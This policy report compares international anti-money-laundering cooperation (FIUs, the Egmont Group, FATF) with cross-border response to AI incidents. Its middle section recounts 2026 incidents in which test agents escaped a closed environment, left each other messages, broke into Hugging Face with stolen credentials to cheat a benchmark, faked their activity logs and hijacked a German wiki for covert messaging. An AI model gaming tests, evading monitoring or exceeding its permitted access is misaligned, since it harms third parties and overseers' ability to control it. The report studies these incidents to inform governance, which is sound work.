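# Lessons from anti-money-laundering cooperation for cross-border AI incident response

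## What is anti-money-laundering cooperation, and why compare AI incidents with it?

Anti-money-laundering cooperation is the system through which governments find criminal money and follow it across borders. It developed after the 1988 Vienna Convention, a United Nations treaty against drug trafficking, and now includes most of the world's countries. Banks and other private businesses do much of the daily work by monitoring their customers and reporting suspicions. National offices analyse the reports and exchange their findings, and an intergovernmental body writes the standards and grades countries against them. Since 2023, several writers on the governance of artificial intelligence have proposed borrowing parts of this system. Few of them have asked the narrower question of whether any of those parts would help when an AI system causes harm in several countries at once.

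Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money or other assets. The UN Development Programme's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy* divides the process into three stages. In placement, criminals bring the money into the financial system, often in small deposits that attract less attention, as the Financial Intelligence Unit of The Gambia explains. In layering, they move it through a series of transactions, commonly into other jurisdictions. In integration, they spend or invest it as though it were clean.

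Suppose a gang in country A takes €900,000 from fraud victims. Its members pay the cash into a dozen local accounts, then use those accounts to pay invoices from a sham consultancy in country B. The consultancy lends the money to a company in country C, which buys a block of flats. The banks in A see customers paying a foreign supplier, the bank in B sees a small firm receiving fees and making a loan, and the authorities in C see a property purchase with foreign finance. Each transaction looks ordinary on its own. The police in A know about the fraud but have no power to inspect financial records in B or C. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's *The International AML/CFT Standards* therefore lists laws that permit information sharing, extradition and mutual legal assistance (formal requests from one state to another for evidence or the seizure of assets) among the things a national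 strategy needs.

### The four links of the chain

Anti-money-laundering cooperation starts with firms such as banks, which must send a confidential suspicious activity report to a national office when they suspect that a customer's money is connected to crime. The Egmont Group's members received 22.6 million of these reports in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026).

That national office is the financial intelligence unit, or FIU. The European Commission describes its tasks as receiving reports of suspicion, analysing them and passing the results to the competent authorities. AML Intelligence (2026), a trade publication, reports that many consider the US unit, FinCEN, created in 1990, the first modern FIU. Of the 139 FIUs that answered an Egmont Group survey, 102 are administrative offices, 18 belong to law enforcement, 2 are judicial and the rest are hybrids. Only 22 conduct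 criminal investigations or prosecutions themselves, and the others pass their analysis to bodies that can.

FIUs exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group, the third link. It began 30 years ago as an informal network of about a dozen units and had 186 members by July 2026, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). Each member must be the central unit of its country or territory, so foreign counterparts know which unit to contact. In 2024, members sent each other 22,625 requests for information. They also made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures, in which a unit sent information likely to be useful to another country without being asked. The Egmont Group leaves investigations to domestic authorities.

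The last link is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF has no treaty behind it, but it writes the standards for what countries should require of their banks and FIUs, sends assessors from other countries to check the results, and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

A Philippine case that judges picked as a model for Egmont's 2024 award shows the links working together at their best. In March 2024, Philippine agencies raided a compound near Manila where trafficked workers ran romance and cryptocurrency scams. The Philippine FIU then went through bank reports on the local mayor's accounts, which dated back to 2006, and found that deposits had jumped once the compound opened. It asked foreign units about the mayor's associates over Egmont's secure network. It learned that two of them had been convicted in Singapore's S$3 billion laundering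 case, and a European unit traced assets worth about €2.6 million to Cyprus. According to the Egmont Group, the authorities have marked about $87 million in assets for forfeiture. However, the case began with the raid, even though the mayor's bank had been filing reports for years. And although the Philippine FIU could locate the Cypriot assets through Egmont, it had to request their seizure through mutual legal assistance, which is slower.

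### What counts as an AI incident, and as a response to one

For AI, the most developed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also works on AI policy. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

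- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, harm from several AI systems interacting, and harm that arises while a company is still developing a system. An incident is "serious" if, for example, someone dies or infrastructure is irreversibly disrupted. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. This matters for cooperation because the small incidents may occur in different countries, and each national authority would then see only a minor event, much as each bank in the laundering example saw only an ordinary payment.

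A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. The OECD has no separate category for near misses and counts them as "AI hazards", meaning anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards also include risks in a system's design or training that have not yet produced any event. There is still disagreement about how far a duty to report should extend to hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts the EU's AI Act, which requires reports only of serious incidents, with proposals to require reports of every incident and near miss.

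People also use "reporting", "sharing" and "response" loosely, as if one implied the others. The distinctions below follow *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a slide deck presented at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop in May 2026. The slides also describe the information-sharing work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

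| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | Exchange of safety-relevant knowledge | Formal notice of a qualifying incident to a designated authority | Coordinated work to contain an incident, limit the damage and recover |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
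| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Among many parties |
| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In this table's terms, a suspicious activity report is a form of incident reporting, since a firm sends it to an authority, though a suspicion is enough to require it. Egmont is a channel for information sharing, restricted to government units. Most of the financial chain exists to tell others that they should act. Police, prosecutors and courts outside the chain handle most of the response, which in finance means stopping a payment or seizing a flat. However, in the Egmont Group survey, 97 of the 139 units had the power to postpone or suspend transactions, and 58 could freeze funds or other assets.

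AI policy has so far focused on the same early stages. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The framework offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action after an incident, as the paper states. One common pitfall listed in the NIST workshop slides is assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the capability to respond.

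### The problem the two fields share

Finance and AI have three conditions in common. Private firms hold the evidence, the harm crosses borders, and legal authority stops at them.

AI services cross borders even in routine use. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might oversee AI models after release, Ansari (2026) points out that one query can involve four jurisdictions. A user in one country can send it to a provider headquartered in a second, which processes it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a vendor in a fourth. If the user is running a fraud, the victims may live in a fifth. The provider has the logs and the victims' police have the complaint, but neither has an obvious reason to know about the other.

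National rules alone do not close this gap. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that adopts it, because people can use AI products across borders, and accidents and misuse spread across borders too. States began to cooperate against money laundering for the same reason, because strict rules in A achieve little if launderers can keep the money in B.

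Existing reporting channels, including the financial one, may miss serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a borrowed channel keeps the reporting trigger of its original purpose, so an AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may create no duty to report, however bad its consequences. If finance has something to offer AI incident response, it is more likely to be a design for a new reporting chain than the use of the existing one.

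### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what

The earliest of the main comparisons covers only FATF, and only the rules in force before anything goes wrong. Ho and colleagues, a group from AI companies and universities, looked for precedents for an international body that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They cite FATF, along with the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications, as an example of the first two functions. On monitoring, they place FATF between self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and a stricter system in which inspectors might visit large data centres, on the partial analogy of nuclear safeguards. FATF checks whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Ho and colleagues also value its influence beyond its full members, since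 many other states adopt its standards because they see an interest in doing so.

In a second line of work, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, as banks must. The check would apply above a threshold of total computing operations, set high enough to cover only the training of the most capable models. The provider can work out that total without looking at the customer's data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip. Above the threshold, it would verify the customer and the people who ultimately own or control it, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. One suggested warning sign is a customer from a country on FATF's high-risk list, so the AI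 scheme would directly use a list made for anti-money-laundering work.

Egan and Heim also draw warnings from finance. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then learned to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, and an AI developer could similarly split a training project among several providers. Egan and Heim's scheme aims at prevention and at closing gaps in export controls. Reports are triggered by a customer's identity and demand for computing power, whether or not any harm has occurred. Egan and Heim note that the records could help investigators later, but they don't say what anyone should do during an incident.

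In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, a policy note for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, Shankar suggests that the Hiroshima process, a 2023 G7 initiative on advanced AI, could grow as FATF did. FATF started with the G7 and grew to 40 members, including China. Shankar also brings national financial intelligence units (FIUs) into the comparison. FIUs gave FATF's recommendations their "teeth" by working together to similar standards, and Shankar wants the AI safety institutes that several governments were then creating to play that part for AI.

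Shankar's proposal relates more closely to incidents than the earlier work does, because one of the Hiroshima principles calls for reporting incidents and sharing information about them, and Shankar expects the safety institutes to help with that. Shankar does not say what an institute would do with a report, but does acknowledge that the proposal lacks a penalty like FATF's lists, which can cause a listed country to lose foreign money. The nearest AI equivalent would be to restrict a country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, and Shankar thinks the G7 would first need far more agreement on AI policy and data protection.

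Ansari makes the strongest claim for the comparison. *Beyond Training* considers three existing systems as models for overseeing AI in use: financial monitoring, the tracking of drug side effects, and aviation safety reporting. Ansari calls the financial system "structurally the closest analogue" because it works transaction by transaction and relies on regulated intermediaries, as oversight of millions of AI queries would have to. Ansari concludes from it that customer checks are feasible at scale, that reporting thresholds need regular adjustment, and that only international bodies such as FATF and Egmont keep cross-border evasion in check. For incident reporting, however, Ansari prefers the aviation model, which separates reporting from liability and uses investigators who are independent of both airlines and regulators.

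Other work on AI incidents also tends to draw its lessons from outside finance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) bases its design on nine case studies in safety-critical industries. Even *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a global database of AI incidents in the financial sector, takes its lessons from healthcare and aviation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists a financial precedent for incident reporting, but it is the whistleblower programme, a different institution from the financial intelligence unit (FIU).

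The preference for aviation's approach makes sense for malfunctions, because the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator can all gain from learning what broke. The approach is less suited to deliberate misuse, where finance may offer more useful lessons. Someone who uses a model to run scams or break into computers has every reason to hide, can move to a provider in another country the next day, and would benefit from knowing that the first provider had filed a report. Banks and financial intelligence units routinely deal with people like this.

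## What happens today when an AI incident crosses a border?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face without being instructed to. Hugging Face is a Franco-American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies later published dated accounts of the breach, which show unusually clearly who finds out about a serious AI incident, in what order and through which channels.

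According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck left messages for each other in a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They got into Hugging Face by combining login credentials they found online with previously unknown software flaws. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

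### Who knew, and when

The dates below come from that account, from the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar activity; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
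| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal service; testing resumes two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself, announces it and states that it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
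| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents. Like the banks in the laundering example, each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions but did not know which model was behind them, while OpenAI had the model but did not know what it had done outside the company. They matched the evidence when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. This took less than a day once OpenAI had the files, and according to the published accounts, the companies' own security teams made the match.

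Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it told. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the agents' hacking only after the FBI had been notified. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's own monitoring produced the alert on 19 July, at least three days after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

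European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them of the breach before disclosing it publicly, and that Anthropic had done the same with a separate incident, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI did not have to report the breach in California, where it is based. An official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the state's AI law, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. US state officials were still seeking information in late August, by which time 15 attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

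The companies also handled most of the response themselves. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own servers. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

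Outsiders have been able to check only part of this account. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. Their work therefore does little to explain why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests.

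### Other incidents in 2026

Similar disclosures followed the breach. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a comparable incident soon afterwards, and The Indian Express reported one involving Google's Gemini in September. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

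Two of the other incidents clearly crossed a border. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, making roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew weeks earlier. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

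Detection can be slow even when an incident affects police in the developer's own country. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to press reports in October.

### What US law requires

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the reporting duties that apply to frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require them to report "critical safety incidents", and all three use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

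- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means an event that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does damage worth over $1 billion
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

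Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach and the financial damage was limited, so only deception could make it reportable. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this possible but doubtful. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may only have been using every available means to solve a task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide anything. The test exception was less of an obstacle, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise that risk somewhat, and this incident was far from causing mass casualties.

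The evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR's later report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This matters for the legal question because the California official gave the state's view on 10 August, more than two weeks before the report came out. The finding does not settle whether the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and all the legal conditions must be met together.

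Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether the conditions apply, even though a report is meant to start one. Banks face less of this problem because they must report on suspicion. California's emergency services office defends the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for ordinary data breaches, but it is harder to defend when a developer's own model was the intruder. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

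Even a report the law requires may not reach other countries. California gives developers 15 days to send one, and Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. California's SB 53 allows state officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. If an incident harmed people in Germany, the obvious route for a Californian report would be through the US federal government, but no federal AI law specifies what should happen to it.

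### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty for the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

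A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, turns "undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the kind of incident. TNW lists five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The German wiki is an early test of these rules. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission about it, but a spokesperson would not say when it arrived, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI met the standard. No one has explained which obligation the report falls under either. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and TNW points out that the code has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no damage. The deadlines also do little if the developer fails to notice an incident, and in this case outside researchers found the agents.

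A second problem is that the AI Act may not cover models that a company has not released. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has described the main model in the Hugging Face breach as an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a closed test and acts on real systems. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

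The ambiguity could affect many of the incidents most relevant to frontier developers, because companies usually have their most capable models in-house before releasing them and may test them with fewer safeguards than they use in public products. OpenAI informed the Commission about the Hugging Face incident before publication, but if its model fell outside Article 55, it did so voluntarily, and another developer could choose not to.

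Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which are defined mainly by their use. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) expressly leaves incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk to Article 55. Because the articles divide incidents by product, an incident involving a hospital system built on a frontier model could raise questions under both.

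Article 78(5) may be the most useful provision for incidents that reach beyond Europe. It allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see it as a way for US authorities to learn about incidents that their own laws do not cover. It is the closest parallel in AI law to the exchange of information between financial intelligence units, but it only permits sharing. A US agency cannot use it to demand a report, and it does not require the AI Office to warn a country where victims live.

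### What other countries require

Most countries whose citizens could be harmed by a frontier model have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 survey of 19 countries and the EU, found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly fall on companies that use AI systems, such as banks and online platforms, because older rules already covered them. Those companies may see the harm, but they are unlikely to have the developer's logs or be able to change the model.

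The survey also draws on Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found three gaps that the survey found again across its own sample. The rules include no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Because of the first gap, small incidents spread over several countries may never be reported anywhere.

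### What governments have agreed with each other

The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, have the only announced government-to-government channel specifically for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026 after President Xi's state visit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government therefore has a publicly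 defined duty to use the channel.

The missing criteria could be dangerous. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. The Hugging Face breach shows how this might happen. For at least four days after announcing the intrusion, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know either. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen a capable attack coming from American infrastructure, and the US government could not have explained it because the developer had not worked it out. The speed of a channel between governments therefore depends on how quickly developers can supply information.

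Two declarations have wider support but are weaker still. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, France or the United Kingdom. The declaration urges governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and to explore creating an international institution, but it gives signatories no specific duty to report anything.

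Companies also signed the Paris Declaration, which followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies, the additional company being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

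The declaration's signatories commit in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the detail, they more cautiously "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration is broader than the state laws because it covers signals that serious harm may be coming as well as harm that has already occurred. But it sets no reporting trigger, deadline or penalty, and it names no office to receive warnings. The French safety group CeSIA has criticised it for lacking means of enforcement. The declaration's firmest promise relevant to incidents is that policy makers will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

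The OECD provides a shared vocabulary, through its voluntary reporting framework, and a public monitor that collects incidents. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align with the framework where possible, so parts of the framework could influence how companies meet a binding duty. The monitor's entry on the breach, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, one day before OpenAI came forward, and attributes the intrusion only to "an autonomous AI agent". The monitor can help researchers follow trends, but another government could not have learned from it whose model to investigate.

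National AI institutes already work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Declaration gives the network a role in making test methods and results easier to compare across countries. To work like financial intelligence units, as Shankar proposes, the institutes would have to receive incident reports and pass them to someone who can act. The twenty-jurisdiction survey found that almost every evaluation body it examined lacks the power to act on its own findings, which suggests the institutes are far from working this way.

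## How does a body without a treaty set rules for most of the world?

The AI agreements of 2026 are mostly declarations that place no legal duty on the governments behind them. FATF's terms are not legally binding either. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which contains the current terms approved by its ministers, states that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Yet 205 countries and territories now belong to FATF or one of its regional partners, and almost all of the world's governments have endorsed its standards.

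### How FATF works

The G7 countries created FATF in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It was officially temporary for its first three decades, and its members had to keep renewing it. In 2004 its 33 members agreed on an eight-year extension, a record according to Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004). Ministers decided to drop the end date in 2019.

Each member country makes a political commitment to implement FATF's standards and to let assessors from other countries evaluate it and publish the results. The members meet in plenary at least three times a year and decide by consensus. The OECD provides the secretariat at its Paris headquarters. Member countries all pay the same base fee, plus an amount that depends on the OECD's scale of contributions.

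FATF is small. In the early 2020s it had 71 staff, some of them on loan, and spent €9.35 million of its budget on salaries, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. Ministers promised more core funding in 2024.

FATF can manage with so few people because other organisations do much of its work. Nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group and its counterparts in West Africa and Latin America, commit to the same standards and evaluate their own members by the same method. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also carry out some evaluations. For example, the IMF led the review of Austria that FATF (2026) adopted in February.

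This history supports the claim that a small club can start without a treaty of its own. However, FATF had two advantages that an AI club might lack. First, the Vienna Convention of a year earlier had obliged its parties to criminalise the laundering of drug money, so FATF's founders did not have to agree on what they were fighting. Governments have no comparable treaty on AI incidents. Second, the G7 countries had the leading financial centres of the time, New York, London and Tokyo. An AI club without the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration, would have little authority over most frontier developers.

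FATF also has no part in live cases. A body that meets three times a year can decide in advance what counts as an incident and which national office must answer a call about one, but someone else has to contact that office when an incident happens.

### From recommendation to national law

FATF published its first Recommendations in 1990, and there are now forty. Some apply to governments, while others describe what a country should require of its banks and other firms. *Understanding the FATF* (Institute for Financial Integrity, 2026), a guide for the private sector, explains several of them. Recommendation 10 covers customer checks and rules out anonymous accounts. Recommendation 11 requires firms to keep transaction records for at least five years, and Recommendation 20 requires them to report suspicions. Under Recommendation 27, supervisors should have the power to inspect firms and make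 them comply.

None of this binds a bank until a country passes a law. A parliament might, for example, turn Recommendation 20 into a statute that requires banks to report to the national FIU and sets a penalty for failing to do so. A bank that doesn't report then breaks its own country's law, and its national supervisor can punish it. The Institute for Financial Integrity notes that FATF has no power to enforce its Recommendations, but that many people treat them as binding in practice. This is partly because a country that ignores them can receive a poor evaluation and then be put on a public list.

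FATF has since used the same system for new subjects. In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, it added terrorist financing to its remit. According to FATF's *20 years*, it wrote eight special recommendations, later nine, and its members promised to apply them rapidly. In 2012 it added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. In October 2018 it extended its rules to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and to the companies that exchange, transfer or hold them for customers.

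The virtual-asset rules are the best guide to how a new technical standard for AI might spread, because they also cover a young industry that serves customers across borders. FATF (2026) reports that by April 2026 assessors had rated 149 countries and territories on these rules. One was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant. About 35% were therefore in the top two categories more than seven years after FATF changed the standard, up from 26% of a smaller group in 2023. Countries with fewer resources have struggled most.

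Countries give a more favourable account of themselves in FATF's annual survey:

| Requirement | What countries reported in 2026 | Countries that assessors found had met or mostly met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risks of virtual assets | 124 of 145 had done an assessment | 48 of 149 |
| License or register providers | 95 of 130 required it | 59 of 149 |
| Make providers take preventive measures, including the "Travel Rule" | 91 of 109 had passed a Travel Rule law | 43 of 149 |

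The Travel Rule requires a company that sends virtual assets to pass on the identity of the sender and the recipient. The survey results and the assessors' ratings are not strictly comparable, because assessors judge more than whether a law or document exists, and some of their ratings predate recent reforms. No one has independently checked the survey answers, and 58 of the 205 countries and territories did not respond.

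The survey also makes recent progress look faster than it was. The share of countries reporting a risk assessment rose from 76% in 2025 to 86% in 2026 because fewer countries answered the question, while the number stayed at 124. The share with a Travel Rule law rose from 73% to 83%, but the number rose by only six, to 91. Of those 91 countries, 55 have not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under the law. FATF thinks this is probably because many of the laws are new.

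Criminals have used the delay. When it announced the survey results in July, FATF (2026) cited a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. Its customers included scam networks and thieves linked to North Korea.

Non-binding standards can therefore become binding national law, but the slow pace would be a serious problem for AI. FATF extended its rules to virtual assets four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most countries still have not met them. An AI standard written around the models of 2026 could be obsolete before most parliaments had voted on it. Provisions that do not depend on the technology, such as a duty to name a national contact point, are the most likely to last.

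Of the nine virtual-asset requirements that assessors rated, countries did best on international cooperation. 87 of the 149 countries had met or mostly met that requirement, twice as many as for preventive measures. A likely explanation is that many authorities could help foreign counterparts using powers they already had, whereas regulating a new industry required new laws and supervisors. If AI follows the same pattern, governments could have working channels for cooperating on incidents well before they agree on detailed duties for developers.

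It is also hard to decide which country should regulate a company that serves the whole world. FATF's standard requires a country to license the virtual-asset companies that are incorporated or located there. Only 39 of 114 countries with licensing rules reported also covering some companies based abroad. Under an AI standard built on the same principle, countries without a frontier developer would depend on regulators in the United States, China and a few other places.

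### Rivals in the same club

The United States and China, both full members of FATF, take part in the same plenary, apply the same Recommendations, and have agreed to let foreign assessors examine their laws and results. In April 2026, the Institute for Financial Integrity expected both to host assessment visits that year. Ministers renewed the general commitment to "rigorous, consistent and risk-based peer assessments" the same month, according to New Kerala's *Global Ministers Unite Against Illicit Finance, Target Fraud & AI Risks* (2026).

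This is useful evidence that strategic rivals can cooperate on technical rules and even accept outside scrutiny. But anti-money-laundering rules mostly target criminals whom both governments want to stop. An AI incident may involve a leading national company, and an honest report could reveal what its unreleased models can do. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult for similar reasons, although they thought major powers could still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

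FATF restricted Russia's participation when relations broke down after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, it barred Russia from leadership roles, from decisions on standards and membership, and from supplying assessors (Ukrinform, *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*). It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023. FATF (2023) gave the war and concerns about arms trading and cyberattacks as its reasons, and cited no failure in Russia's controls on money laundering. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that Russia could no longer attend meetings or see documents. Russia's ambassador in Washington called the decision "a dangerous step" that would damage the fight against financial crime.

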